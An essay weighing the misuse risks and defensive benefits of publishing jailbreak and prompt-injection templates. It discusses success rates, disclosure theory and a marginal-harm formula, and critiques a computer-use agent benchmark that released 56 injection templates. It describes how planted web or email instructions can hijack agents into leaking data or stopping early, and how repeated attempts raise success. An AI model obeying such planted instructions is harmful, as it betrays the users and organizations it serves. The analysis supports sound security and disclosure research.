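# Releasing red-teaming attack templates: the risk of misuse and the benefit to defenders

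## What an attack template is and what its release can change

An attack template is a reusable text, often with a slot for the attacker's goal, meant to make an AI system break its rules or abandon the task its user gave it. Researchers write these templates for red-teaming, which means searching a system for weaknesses before someone hostile finds them. Some then publish the full templates as part of a benchmark, a standard test that other people can run on other systems. Anyone can download them, including companies that want to check their own assistants, students who want to repeat the experiment, and fraudsters.

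Whether releasing attack templates is a good idea depends on how much they add to what attackers can already do and how much they help defenders. One argument for release is that the templates have low success rates against frontier models, the most capable models at a given date, so the added harm is small. Both this argument and the objections to it rely on a few terms that people in the field use loosely.

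### The parts of a benchmark

The parts of a red-teaming benchmark differ considerably in how useful they are to an attacker. Benchmarks for agents, which are AI systems that take actions as well as write text, include ordinary tasks such as booking a day's leave on a mock staff website or answering an email. The harmful requests plainly state something a model should refuse. The attack templates are the texts that a tester wraps around those requests, or plants among the tasks, to get past the refusal. Scoring code determines which attempts succeeded, and logs record what each system did each time.

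The tasks are harmless, and the list of requests is mostly harmless too. A person who wants instructions for a weapon already knows what to ask for, and the obstacle is the model's refusal to answer.

In *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) sent 264 harmful requests, 24 for each of 11 kinds of harm, to eight open-weight models, first as plain requests and then transformed by known jailbreaks. Anyone can download the parameters of an open-weight model, so its developer cannot recall or update every copy. A jailbreak is an attack in which the user tries to get content or help that the model should refuse. The jailbreaks raised the rate of unsafe answers from 11.08% to 18.65% across all categories, from 3.65% to 17.85% for indiscriminate weapons, and from 1.56% (three answers out of 192) to 16.67% for violent crime. Role-play and template attacks produced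 unsafe answers 35.7% of the time on average, while encodings, direct overrides and small perturbations of the text each did so between 12.0% and 14.9% of the time.

These figures are rough. Maple and colleagues had screened the requests beforehand and favoured those that most systems refused, so the gap does not describe harmful requests in general. Their automated judge also wrongly flagged 37.9% of the safe answers in a separate, human-labelled set of answers produced under attack. Its error rate must have been lower in the main run, because that many false flags would have pushed the overall figure above 18.65%. Some of the rise under attack may still come from the judge's errors on oddly formatted answers, but the tenfold rise for violent crime is large enough that a fair number of such errors would not explain it away.

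Attacks do not always help the attacker. Three of the eight models gave fewer unsafe answers under attack than without it, and Maple and colleagues could not tell whether those models had detected the attacks or merely failed to follow them.

Even scoring code can help an attacker, because an automated search for new attacks needs a way to tell success from failure. An attack text found by a search that rewards success is called an optimized attack, as opposed to a hand-written attack, which a person composes without any search. Logs carry a different risk, because they show which template worked on which system, so an attacker can skip the trial and error. Authors can release some of these parts without the others. Maple and colleagues, for example, published their methods and pooled results but kept the templates, attack code and detailed records for authorized reviewers, an arrangement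 called controlled access.

### Attack success rate

The attack success rate is the share of attack attempts in a test that reach the attacker's goal. Suppose a tester combines ten templates with ten harmful goals, tries each of the 100 combinations once on one model, and counts six successes. The rate is 6%. If the six successes come from six different templates, no template works more than 10% of the time. If all six come from the same template, that one works 60% of the time and the other nine never work, so the published average of 6% doesn't match the success rate of any template.

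A measured success rate of zero needs similar care, because it doesn't show that the attack never works. If an attack works 14% of the time, about one in twenty tests of twenty attempts each will record no successes.

Success rates also depend on how a study defines success. Maple and colleagues sometimes could not reproduce the rates in the original papers on the attacks they used, which they attributed partly to the lack of a standard definition. Some studies count an attack as successful if the model does not explicitly refuse. Others require a substantive attempt at an answer, or an answer that fulfils the harmful request. For agents, the usual test is whether the system carried out the attacker's instruction, but testers can count an intermediate step or only the final goal. Saban (2026), in *Domain-Conditioned Safety in Frontier Computer-Using Agents*, points to WASP, a 2025 benchmark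 of attacks on agents that browse the web. Its best-known figure, 58.3% against Claude 3.5 Sonnet, counts an intermediate step, at which the agent has departed from its user's task. The attacker's final goal was achieved in 0 to 17% of cases, depending on the model. A success rate is hard to interpret without the model, the date and the definition of success.

### Who chooses the target

In a jailbreak, the attacker is typically the user, who controls the model's input, according to *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026). In a prompt injection, a third party plants instructions in material that an AI system reads on someone else's behalf, such as a web page, an incoming email or a shared document. The user may never see the planted text. The attack works because a language model receives its instructions and the material it reads in a single stream.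 No enforced boundary separates them, according to *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026), and the model relies on learned rules of thumb to decide which instruction to follow.

Many authors also use "injection" for cases where a user's own message overrides an application's instructions, and they call the third-party form "indirect". Jailbreak and injection techniques overlap. *SoK* (2026), a systematic catalogue of prompt injection, defines a jailbreak by its goal and target and an injection by how it works, but it keeps several constructions that began in jailbreak research because they recur in injections. A template released to test refusals may therefore be useful for hijacking an agent.

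For a decision about release, the difference that matters most is who picks the model under attack.

Someone who wants a model's help with a crime can try every model on the market and every old one still available for download, and needs only one to comply. A frontier model's resistance does not prevent the crime if a weaker model will do. The chosen model's abilities limit the harm, and a model from several years ago may be of little help with anything difficult. But a model with weak safeguards can still be capable. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) gives the example of DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight model from January 2025, whose stronger reasoning makes misuse more practical where jailbreaks still work.

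An attacker may not need a template for an open-weight model. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) explain in *International AI Safety Report 2026* that people can retrain such a model until its safeguards are gone, but that many users lack the skill or incentive to do so. A ready-made template might still help those users.

In prompt injection, by contrast, the victim's organization has chosen the model, perhaps two years ago, and the attacker has to work with it. The value of a successful attack then depends on what the system is permitted to do. If an assistant that reads a company's incoming mail can only write summaries for a clerk, a planted instruction can at worst produce a misleading summary. If the assistant can also send mail and open the customer database, the same template, with the same success rate, can leak the database.

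In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, published in December 2025, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) treats prompt injection as a case of the "confused deputy", an old computer security problem in which a system with privileges acts on behalf of someone who has none. Programmers can fix the classical version, but the NCSC considers language models "inherently confusable" and recommends reducing the risk and limiting the damage. For organizations, according to the trade outlet SecurityBrief UK, that means controlling which internal systems an AI component can reach and which actions it can trigger.

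An attacker who does not care who the victim is can regain some choice over which model to attack by planting one text where many systems will read it and waiting for a vulnerable one. How much this helps the attacker depends on how many organizations still run older models that the developer has since replaced.

### Marginal uplift and marginal risk

Attackers had tools before any given benchmark came out, and a fair judgement of the release has to subtract them. Marginal uplift is what a release adds to an attacker's ability beyond what was already available. Marginal risk is the expected harm that a release adds, compared with not releasing:

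marginal risk = expected harm with the release − expected harm without it

The idea became prominent in the dispute over whether developers should publish their models' parameters. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) defined the marginal risk of open models as the extent to which they increase harm from intentional misuse beyond closed models or existing technology such as web search. They surveyed seven kinds of misuse and found that past studies had not clearly assessed marginal risk in most cases. An uplift study measures uplift directly. Bengio and colleagues describe it as a comparison between people who do a task with an AI system and people who have only a baseline, such as the internet. The same design would suit templates. Researchers would give one group the new release and another group everything already public, then compare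 how far each group got.

The analogy between models and templates has limits. A template gives access to what the target can already do but adds no expertise in weapons or fraud, so its uplift, unlike a model's, depends on the target. A template can also become less effective over time. The developer of a hosted model can change the model for everyone at once to weaken a known template, but Bengio and colleagues point out that the developer of an open-weight model cannot guarantee that users will adopt a fix.

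The risk added by releasing attack templates depends on more than their success rate. Suppose that without a release, attackers would make 1,000 attempts in a year and 2% would succeed, giving 20 successes. With the templates public, newcomers join in, attempts rise to 3,000 and the success rate rises to 3%, giving 90 successes. The release has added 70 successes even though the success rate stayed low. The marginal risk is the harm from those 70, minus the harm defenders prevent because they could read the templates too. Formal models of disclosure try to capture this trade-off. Conversely, releasing a template that succeeds 80% of the time adds almost no risk if it has been on public forums for a year and every interested attacker already has a copy.

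*International AI Safety Report* (2025) warned of a "boiling frog" scenario in the release of AI models, in which developers add one minor marginal risk after another until the total is large. It held that someone must first set a tolerable level of risk against which to compare each step. Attack templates raise the same problem because each release becomes part of the baseline for the next, so every author in a long series can honestly report a small addition while the public stock keeps growing. A comparison on the day of release also does not settle how much harm may follow later. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* makes this point about models, and it holds for a template whenever people start to use it on systems its author never tested.

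### The argument from low success rates

The argument for release based on success rates is that a template can add harm only where it works, and hardly any attempt succeeded when testers tried these templates on the newest models. Those are the models that attackers have reason to care about, so publishing the templates adds little harm. Saban offers a version of this argument in defence of CUA-Handcrafted, a benchmark that includes 56 hand-written templates. The argument fails without the premise about which models attackers care about, but that premise is easy to leave out.

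Even if the newest models resist a template, some older models do not. A person who wants forbidden content can choose an older model, and a person who plants instructions on a web page will reach whatever models the visiting agents run. Someone who favours release can answer that few organizations still use the vulnerable models, or that attackers have had templates for them for years. Either answer may be right in a particular case, but a test on the newest models gives no evidence for it.

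## What theory says about when publication favours attackers

People were arguing about whether to publish dangerous knowledge long before anyone attacked a language model. Many software engineers reject security through obscurity because they believe that if outsiders can see how a system works, they will find its flaws and the owner will fix them. Armies, by contrast, keep information such as maps of their minefields secret. *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security* (Swire, 2004) sorts such cases by how much disclosure helps attackers and how much it helps defenders. In the standard case of open-source software, whose code anyone can read, disclosure helps defenders a lot and attackers little. The reverse is true of military secrets. Publishing a working attack template probably helps both sides, so neither the engineers' view nor the armies' practice settles whether to publish it.

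Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, split these two considerations into smaller ones and applied them to AI research. In their account, publication helps attackers if they would not otherwise have the knowledge and are able to use it. It helps defenders if the knowledge is new to them too, more people then work on a fix, a fix exists, and the fix can reach everyone who needs it. Shevlane and Dafoe weigh only security and leave out the ordinary benefits of open science.

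### What attackers gain

A template adds nothing for an attacker who already has it or could easily write it. In *Is this Paper Dangerous?*, Shapiro and Siegel (2010) applied this point to a government deciding whether to publish a weakness that terrorists could exploit. In their simplest case, with one target, publishing makes the attackers more likely to know about the weakness but usually makes an attack less likely to succeed, because more people can help to defend the target.

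Suppose there is an 80% chance that attackers already know a template, that they will use it if they know it, and that half of such attacks succeed. The chance of a successful attack is then 40%. If publication ensures that attackers know the template but lets defenders cut the success rate to 30%, the chance of a successful attack falls to 30%, and publishing is the right choice. If there were only a 10% chance that attackers already knew the template, publishing it would raise the chance of a successful attack from 5% to 30%.

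Shapiro and Siegel suggest searching the internet as a rough check on what attackers know. Template writers can do the same, though finding a similar trick on a forum is weaker evidence that attackers know a template than finding the same text.

Withholding a template also achieves less when attackers can find it by trial and error. Swire (2001), in *What Should be Hidden and Open in Computer Security*, used the example of a pit covered with leaves, which may catch the first intruder but won't catch the second if the first survives and warns others. Secrecy works best when attackers get one try, learn little from it and cannot share what they learn. Most attacks on software, however, take little effort, can be repeated and are easy to share.

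There are exceptions. *Re: Security & Obscurity* (Aitel, 2004), a post to a security mailing list, quotes an exchange between Aitel and Swire. Aitel had objected to one of Swire's examples, arguing that an attacker can run any program as often as necessary. Swire replied that an attacker can't do this when the program runs on someone else's system and the attacker lacks continuous access to it.

AI systems differ in the same way. An attacker who has downloaded an open-weight model can try thousands of texts on it without anyone noticing. The developer of a hosted model can see the attempts and close accounts. Someone who plants an instruction in an email to a company's assistant may never learn why it failed, or even whether the assistant read it. That attacker may gain the most from a public template because someone else has already tested it, particularly if the benchmark's logs show how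 it did on the same model. The gain shrinks if the attacker can work out which model the company uses and practise on it privately. It is hard to estimate how much an attacker learns from each attempt. A reviewer on Shostack + Friends Blog made this complaint about Swire's model, which ranks its factors only as high or low.

Attackers also differ in what they can do with a publication. Shevlane and Dafoe expect the largest effect on people in a "Goldilocks zone", who are skilled enough to apply the knowledge but not to have discovered it. The zone includes much less skilled people when a publication is ready to run, which they call the "script kiddie" case, after hackers' slang for people who follow someone else's recipe. Swire, who had interviewed network security experts, wrote that such a person may be unable to continue when a single step goes wrong, while a better hacker would find a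 way round it.

Finished attack templates are close to the script-kiddie case, since the user often only has to fill in a goal and paste the text. Describing the technique but withholding the templates hinders the least skilled attackers, though an expert can rebuild the templates from the description. This protection may be temporary. Shevlane and Dafoe warn that a publication without practical tools often triggers further work that makes the knowledge easier to apply.

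### Why it matters whether anyone can patch the weakness

Publishing helps defenders partly by drawing more people into defence. Shapiro and Siegel argue that a government gains from openness when analysts on its side find and fix weaknesses faster than terrorists find and exploit them. They think this is usually so, because terrorist groups are small and do little research. It is much less clear that defenders of AI systems have such an advantage over attackers.

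Some defenders also need the help less than others. Shevlane and Dafoe point out that large technology companies are often the most likely to make the relevant discovery themselves. The same is presumably true of big AI developers, who can write their own attack templates. A small firm that has built an assistant on someone else's model has more to gain from published templates.

Publication can also push a reluctant owner to act. An owner who would bear only part of the damage from an attack has reason to spend too little on preventing it. Shapiro and Siegel cite American nuclear power plants, where public audit reports on weak defences helped to overcome the industry's resistance to stricter standards. A company whose assistant leaks customer data is in a similar position, because its customers bear much of the loss. But the pressure may have little effect. According to *Is Finding Security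 Holes a Good Idea*, an older analysis of software flaws, there was no good evidence that embarrassment made vendors write safer products.

More defenders and more pressure help little if nobody can fix the weakness. Software is a favourable case for disclosure because programmers can often write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and automatic updates carry it to users. Even so, *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* found that attacks spread faster and further after full disclosure of a flaw than after limited disclosure.

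Shevlane and Dafoe contrast software with master-key systems, in which one key opens every door in a building. In 2003 a researcher published a way to derive the master key from an ordinary one. The only complete fix was to replace the whole system in each building. The researcher came from computer security, where publishing flaws was normal, but locksmiths called him irresponsible.

AI researchers took many of their ideas about disclosure from software too. When OpenAI held back the larger versions of its text generator GPT-2 in February 2019, it described the staged release as an experiment in "responsible disclosure", a term from software security. Its critics used arguments from the same field to demand full release.

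Shevlane and Dafoe thought the analogy was unreliable. AI systems can imitate people, so their misuse often exploits how people deal with one another. Criminals had recently used a synthetic voice to impersonate a chief executive by phone. The fraud worked because people recognize each other by voice, a habit no software update can remove. Detecting fake voices might help, but attackers can train their systems to evade a detector, and a company might have to monitor ordinary calls to use one. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would make security worse in "a significant fraction of cases", and more often than publishing computer security research would.

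That argument does not carry over directly to attack templates. The telephone fraud used an AI system as a weapon, but a template attacks the AI system itself. Because that system is software, somebody can usually retrain it, put a filter in front of it or limit what it may do. In that respect, templates look more like software flaws than fake voices.

The weaknesses that attack templates exploit are still harder to deal with than most software flaws. Shevlane and Dafoe ask whether a weakness is "baked into the fundamentals of the system" or could be removed by a fairly superficial change. The NCSC's view that language models are inherently confusable suggests that prompt injection is a fundamental weakness. A developer can train a model to resist a published template and its close relatives, but a differently worded attack may still get through.

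A fix also doesn't reach everyone, especially people who run their own copies of an open-weight model. Restricting an agent's permissions limits the damage whichever template the attacker uses, but each organization has to do it for itself. In the worst case described in Swire's 2001 draft, the defenders have patched everything they can, a flaw remains, and openness only helps more attackers learn how to exploit it. An organization that runs an unmaintained model with wide permissions, and has no plans to change either, is roughly in that position.

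Coordinated disclosure, which means telling the affected developer about a weakness before publishing it, is also more useful when the weakness can be patched. With ordinary software, the wait gives the developer time to write and distribute a patch. If the developer can fix only some of the vulnerable systems, a month's delay gives it time to protect those but only postpones attacks on the rest.

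An author might instead try to tell only the defenders. Shapiro and Siegel think this works best when the weakness belongs to a known target, because the owner is easy to identify, and badly when nobody can say in advance which experts would find the information useful. If a jailbreak works on one company's model, the author can report it to that company. A prompt injection that works on thousands of firms' agents has no obvious recipient. Swire's model favours disclosure when there are many third-party users and no way to reach only the friendly ones, but attackers also have more targets in that case.

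### Six steps for assessing a set of templates

An author weighing these factors also needs a structure for the assessment. Kapoor and colleagues proposed six steps for judging the marginal risk of open models, and with a few changes the steps suit a set of templates.

1. Identify the threat. The author names the misuse, the likely attackers and their resources. Jailbreaks and prompt injections need separate assessments even where they share a template.
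2. Estimate the risk that exists without the release. This means finding out what attackers already do to such systems, and which templates or other methods they have, such as retraining an open-weight model.
3. List the existing defences. Kapoor and colleagues note that an email filter can catch a fraudulent message whether a person or a machine wrote it. Similarly, an agent that needs a clerk's approval before it sends money has some protection against any template, old or new.
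4. Look for evidence of marginal risk. A success rate alone is not evidence of this kind. If the new templates work in 5% of attempts on some system, they add little where public templates also reach 5%, and a good deal where public templates never work.
5. Ask how easily defenders could respond to the new risk. This is where patchability comes in, along with who would have to act and whether the templates themselves would help to train or test a defence.
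6. State the uncertainties and assumptions. An author may be assuming, for instance, that attackers will use the templates as published, that most organizations have moved to newer models, or that developers will act on a warning.

In the fourth step, Kapoor and colleagues allow publication to be compared with baselines other than doing nothing, such as a more restricted release. For templates, this would mean asking how much risk full publication adds to that of controlled access, which includes the risk that a vetted recipient might leak the files.

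Kapoor and colleagues applied their steps to two kinds of misuse. They judged the marginal risk of open models to be low for the automated discovery of software flaws, because attackers already had tools for it, and defenders could also use the models and had better access to their own systems than attackers did. But they judged the risk to be considerable for sexual images made of people without their consent, because open models had made it much easier for non-experts to produce such images of specific people, and the models were too widespread for anyone to stop their use.

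Attack templates resemble both cases. Defenders can run them on their own systems, as they can with flaw-finding tools. But templates also let non-experts carry out attacks that used to take skill, and nobody can withdraw them once people have downloaded them. Which resemblance matters more depends on the set of templates, and an author who follows the six steps must at least state which one it is.

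These frameworks do not determine whether to publish. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that theirs provides no way to weigh the benefits of a release against its marginal risk, and that it covers only risks someone has already thought of.

### A formula for the added harm

The security part of that weighing can take the form of a subtraction. Neither Shevlane and Dafoe nor Shapiro and Siegel reduce the question to a single formula for attack templates, but their factors fit into one fairly easily. Divide the deployed AI systems into groups that run similar models with similar permissions. Then:

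added harm = sum over all groups of (extra attempts × success rate × loss per success) − harm prevented

Extra attempts are attacks on that group that would not have happened without the release. Their number depends on how many people already had an equally good template, how many newcomers can use this one, and how many systems there are to attack.

The success rate here is the rate against deployed systems, including their filters and restrictions. A rate that a tester measured on the bare model may be too high, or too low if attackers adapt the template to their target.

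Loss per success covers money, privacy and physical harm, as far as these can be expressed in one unit. It depends mainly on what the agent can do in a prompt injection, and on whether the model's answer is useful and what the person does with it in a jailbreak.

A release prevents harm through defences that it makes possible and that nobody would otherwise have built. The harm prevented can include harm from attacks that use quite different templates, if the improved defences stop those too. If a developer already had an equivalent private collection, the release prevents no additional harm through that developer's defences.

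The formula leaves out the added successes of attackers who would have attacked anyway. In the earlier example, attempts rose from 1,000 to 3,000 and successes rose by 70. The formula counts the 60 added successes by new attackers but not the 10 by existing ones. Where that matters, each group needs another term: existing attempts × rise in success rate × loss per success.

The following figures are invented, and leave aside the harm prevented.

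| Group of systems | Extra attempts in a year | Success rate | Loss per success | Added harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assistants on a frontier model | 10,000 | 0.5% | $200 | $10,000 |
| Assistants on an older model | 2,000 | 20% | $200 | $80,000 |
| Agents on an older model that can make payments | 100 | 20% | $5,000 | $100,000 |

The total is $190,000. If a better test showed that the templates never work on the frontier model, the total would fall to $180,000. The test determines only one factor in one of the three terms, and that term was already small. The payment agents account for more than half the harm, even though they attract only 100 extra attempts.

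With other figures, the author who relied on the frontier result would be right. If almost nobody still ran the older model, so that the release led to only 20 extra attempts on the second group and one on the third, those two groups would add a total of $1,800. The frontier model would then account for most of the harm, and its low success rate would be a good reason to call the release safe. So the argument from low success rates needs a claim about how many extra attempts there will be elsewhere. Saban's measured rates for the 56 templates in CUA-Handcrafted can fill in part of the success-rate column, but the number of extra attempts, in the column to its left, can't be derived from success rates.

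The harm that defenders prevent can also reverse the result. If defenders used the templates to prevent $250,000 of harm, the release would reduce overall harm by $60,000, despite the successful attacks it caused. An author who counts this benefit has to show that defenders would use the templates this way and could not have prevented the same harm with templates they already had.

The terms can also affect one another. Shapiro and Siegel found that when there are several targets, protecting the one attackers prefer may send them to their second choice. If developers use a public set to harden their frontier models, some attackers will presumably turn to systems built on older ones. The release would then work as intended in the first row of the table but raise the number of attempts in the other two. An author therefore can't credit a release with the attacks it prevents on well-maintained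 systems without asking where those attackers go next.

An author will rarely have a good figure for every factor, but can often tell which missing figure could change the answer. In the example above, it is the number of attacks on older systems.

### Many small releases and a rising baseline

The "boiling frog" worry is that small harms from individual publications add up. If fifty research groups each publish a set of templates that leads to 20 additional successful attacks a year, together they add 1,000 attacks a year. Shevlane and Dafoe suggest that researchers ask "what decision would I want rolled out across the whole field?" instead of judging each publication on its own.

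The figure of 1,000 assumes that the fifty sets do not overlap. If the fiftieth mostly repeats tricks from the others, it adds almost nothing and the true total is far lower. But an unfamiliar set could add more than its share, since a model trained against the other forty-nine may still be vulnerable to it. Benefits also accumulate, because fifty varied sets give defenders a much better test than one. If the whole field kept its templates private, small firms might have none to test with. So Shevlane and Dafoe's question does not always lead to secrecy, but it does rule out treating a small marginal risk as sufficient grounds for release, because an author who reasons that way has to accept the same reasoning from everyone else.

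They also recommend judging a line of research by where it is heading, as well as by the paper at hand. Some people argued that OpenAI was too cautious over GPT-2 because the model's text was too hard to control for use in disinformation campaigns, but later research soon began to remove that difficulty. A template that rarely works may likewise be useful to someone who improves it, so it would be a mistake for its author to assess only the published wording.

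The rising baseline is harder to deal with, and the two frameworks conflict on it. Kapoor and colleagues compare a release with everything already available, including what other researchers have published. Shevlane and Dafoe let an author consider what attackers could discover for themselves or get from one another, but think the author should disregard the argument that a paper adds little to the existing literature, or that another group will soon publish the same thing. The case for release is therefore stronger under both frameworks if the new templates are already circulating on a criminal forum, but only under Kapoor and colleagues' framework if they resemble the contents of three earlier benchmarks.

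One reason to count the earlier benchmarks is that people will still have them even if a new set is withheld, so an estimate that ignores them exaggerates what withholding can achieve. Defences may also have improved since their release, partly because of them. Measuring from a time before any templates were public would attribute to the latest release attacks that current systems would stop.

This is a good reply for an author who wants to predict what publishing one finished set will do, but a poor one for a conference or funder writing a rule for hundreds of future sets, because the rule will help determine the baseline. Such an institution should ask Shevlane and Dafoe's question about the whole field. It could also fix a starting date and keep a running total of what all releases since then have added. Kapoor and colleagues' framework allows this because it permits baselines other than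 the present. Individual authors are somewhere in between, since other researchers copy them.

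## A benchmark that released 56 templates and called the added risk small

CUA-Handcrafted is a benchmark that tests computer-using agents, which look at a screen and then click and type as a person would. Saban, of Patronus AI and the University of California, Berkeley, built it to find out whether kinds of prompt injection that had worked in earlier papers would still work on new models. It is a good case for trying out the formula because Saban published the templates, measured how often they worked, and gave reasons for thinking that their release adds little risk.

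### The benchmark and its licences

The benchmark has eight mock websites, including a staff portal, a bank, a shop and an email service. An agent gets one of 30 tasks. Of these, 24 take several actions, such as filling in and submitting a leave request, and six are short tasks that only require reading something off the page. The 56 attack templates fall into eight categories, including theft of data or passwords and denial of service, which here means getting the agent to stop before it has finished. Saban wrote them all by hand, partly from prose descriptions in earlier papers whose authors had mostly not released their exact attack texts.

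Saban ran 793 episodes in several stages, where an episode is one attempt by one agent at one task. In 564 of them, two older models, Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o, did the six reading tasks. In another 71, the same two models did longer tasks. The remaining 158 episodes, a fifth of the total, used Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4, the study's frontier models as of April 2026. The main result therefore rests on a much smaller test than the total suggests.

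The release contains the websites, tasks, templates, scoring code and logs. The code has an MIT licence, and the templates and logs have a Creative Commons licence, CC-BY-4.0. Both let anyone copy, change and sell the material for any purpose, as long as they keep the credit and the licence notice. Saban also deposited a copy with Zenodo, an archive for research data. One command repeats the tests, and the software works with open-weight models and with models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google.

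### Results

| Models | Test | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 (older) | Six reading tasks | 17 of 276 (6.16%) |
| GPT-4o (older) | Six reading tasks | 19 of 276 (6.88%) |
| Claude Sonnet 4 (older) | Longer tasks | 0 of 95 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 (frontier, April 2026) | Longer tasks | 0 of 140 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 (frontier, April 2026) | Small automated search | 0 of 100 |

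The successes on older models at least show that the scoring code can recognize a successful attack. They come from a test of 46 templates on each of the six reading tasks. Saban reports that the agent stopped early in nearly all of these successes, and that denial-of-service templates worked 36.7% of the time on each model.

These figures aren't fully consistent. If each template ran once per task, a rate of 36.7% most likely means 11 successes in 30 attempts, which would leave six successes on Sonnet 4 and eight on GPT-4o in other categories. Some of those may also have been early stops recorded under another label. The released logs should show what the agents did.

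Saban also varied the standing instructions that an agent receives before its task. Some versions warned it not to trust anything on a web page, and one told it to follow any notices it found there. Sonnet 4.6 resisted in all 24 runs, so Saban concludes that its resistance comes from training and does not depend on careful instructions. If so, even a small firm that writes its instructions badly would benefit. But each of the four versions had only about six runs, and an attack that works 30% of the time has about a one-in-eight chance of failing six times in a row.

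The automated search, which cost about $10, tried variations on five templates in two tasks, with five attempts for each combination on each model. The search program received only a success or failure result for each attempt, and since none succeeded, it had no successes to guide later variations. Saban presents the search as a test of an attacker with a small budget and does not claim that a better-funded one would fail.

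### The argument for release

Saban argues for release in its answers to the ethics questions on a checklist from NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference. It concedes that an adversary could in principle use the templates, but says the marginal misuse risk is small because they never succeeded on frontier models. Its answer on safeguards likewise says that the models already resist these attacks, "so the marginal uplift from release is small."

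A third answer, on the work's wider effects, acknowledges that someone could use the 56 ready-made templates against weaker or older agents, and cites the 6–7% success rates. But the two answers that call the risk small rely only on the frontier result, and none of the three answers estimates how many older agents are in use or how often anyone would attack them.

The checklist also lists several safeguards:

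- The web addresses in the templates use an ending reserved for testing, so they lead nowhere on the public internet. This stops an agent from sending data to a stranger by accident during a test. An attacker can simply substitute a working address.
- The tasks and templates contain no real personal data, account numbers or passwords. This protects people whose details might otherwise have appeared in the files, but not the victims of a later attack.
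- The documentation states that the benchmark is for research and red-teaming. The licences do not make this a condition.
- The release includes no optimized attacks. Saban calls this withholding them, but adds that there were none to withhold. Elsewhere in the paper, Saban urges other researchers to publish theirs, so that people can reproduce their results.

The first two are sensible precautions for testing. None of the four does much to stop someone from misusing a template, so the argument for release has to depend on the success rates.

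Saban also warns readers not to cite the benchmark as evidence that frontier agents are safe in deployment, because optimized attacks would succeed far more often. The warning is consistent with the checklist, which covers only the templates as published. In *BrowseSafe++*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) raised the success rate of planted instructions on GPT-5.5 from 0.49% to 65.23% of tasks by revising them over as many as 64 attempts.

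### What zero in 140 can establish

Saban gives a 95% upper bound of 2.60% on the success rate after zero successes in 140 attempts. If the true rate were 2.60%, 140 attempts would still have a one-in-forty chance of producing no successes. At higher rates, that chance would be smaller.

A rate of 2.60% is low for a single attempt, but attackers can try again. If attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is:

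1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

With *p* at 2.60% and *n* at 100, the chance is about 93%. With *p* at 0.1%, it is only about 10%. Saban's result is consistent with both rates, and at 0.1%, 87% of such tests would record no successes, as Saban's did. The rate could therefore be high enough that a persistent attacker would almost certainly get through, but the data do not show that it is.

A hundred attempts is a realistic number. In the public contest described in *LLMail-Inject* (2025), teams that got past the easiest of three detection defences made an average of 89 submissions before their first success. For the hardest, the average was 506. A few very persistent teams probably raised these averages, since the spread was larger than the averages.

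Attempts may not be independent. In *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (2026), repeated attempts on a small open-weight model came close to independence. The best family of attacks worked about half the time, so ten independent attempts would almost always have included a success. Sending the same text ten times produced at least one success 93.6% of the time. Large models can be much further from independence. According to VentureBeat, Anthropic's own tests of Claude Opus 4.6 on a graphical interface, without extra safeguards, found a success rate of 17.8% for one attempt and 78.6% by the 200th. If the attempts had been independent, eight would have been enough to reach that level.

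So the 93% figure probably overstates what an attacker would gain by sending one template 100 times to similar agents. Saban also ran the models at their most repeatable setting where possible, and at that setting a template that fails once will usually fail again. An attacker who varies the template, the task or the target can expect to gain more from 100 attempts.

The 140 episodes also appear to include four without an attack. In the first frontier stage, each of the two models did three tasks, once without an attack and once under each of eight attacks, for a total of 54 episodes. Saban later excluded one task, which left 36 episodes, four of them without an attack. The other three stages had 40, 24 and 40 episodes, which brings the total to 140. There were therefore at most 136 attacks, which raises the upper bound only slightly, to 2.68%.

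### The excluded bank task

The exclusion matters more. The excluded task asked the agent to read an account balance from a bank's website. Each frontier model failed it once under a denial-of-service attack by declaring the task finished without giving a balance. With this task included, Saban's total is 2 successful attacks in 158 episodes, or 1.27%, with an upper bound of 4.49%. Six of those episodes had no attack, so the rate per attack is 2 in 152, or 1.3%.

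Saban excluded the task because the balance on the page had changed during the experiment and no longer matched the answer in the scoring code, so an agent that read the page correctly would have received no credit. This is a good reason to discard the task when measuring how well agents do their work, but a poor one when measuring attacks, because the right answer doesn't affect whether an agent stopped without giving a balance. Saban reports both totals but describes the exclusion as conservative, although it makes the result look better.

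The bank task was the only pure reading task that the frontier models attempted. The denial-of-service attack ran on it once per model and succeeded both times. Two runs are far too few to estimate a rate, but the older models had trouble with the same kind of run. In another stage, Saban recorded Sonnet 4.6 giving in to a similar attack, then fixed a bug and reran the test, and the model resisted. Saban attributes the difference to randomness in the model's output. If that is right, this kind of attack sometimes succeeds.

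### Which templates and tasks the frontier models faced

The older and frontier models did different tasks, so the drop in attack success from 6.5% to zero may not reflect progress from one generation to the next. The successful attacks on older models came from the six reading tasks, which the frontier models never attempted. On longer tasks, Sonnet 4 did as well as its successors, with no successful attacks in 95 episodes, though 30 of those were repeats. GPT-4o stopped early once in six episodes, but it could not complete the longer tasks even without an attack. The results are consistent with agents of either generation being easier to interrupt during short tasks than long ones.

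The frontier models were also not tested on all 56 templates. According to Saban, three of the four frontier stages used 8, 10 and 10 attacks. The remaining stage had 24 episodes, so even with a different template in each, the total would be 52. The claim that frontier models resist the released templates is therefore partly an extrapolation from tested templates to untested ones, which is reasonable where the untested ones are simple.

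Some failed attacks are also uninformative because the agent could not do its own task. In the last stage, GPT-5.4 ran out of steps in all ten of its attempts to answer an email. Counting only episodes in which the agent completed its task, the result for that stage is 0 in 28 instead of 0 in 40. *RedTeamCUA* (Liao, Jones and colleagues, 2025) found that agents often tried to carry out an attacker's goal but lacked the skill. A more capable agent with the same weakness would have completed the attack.

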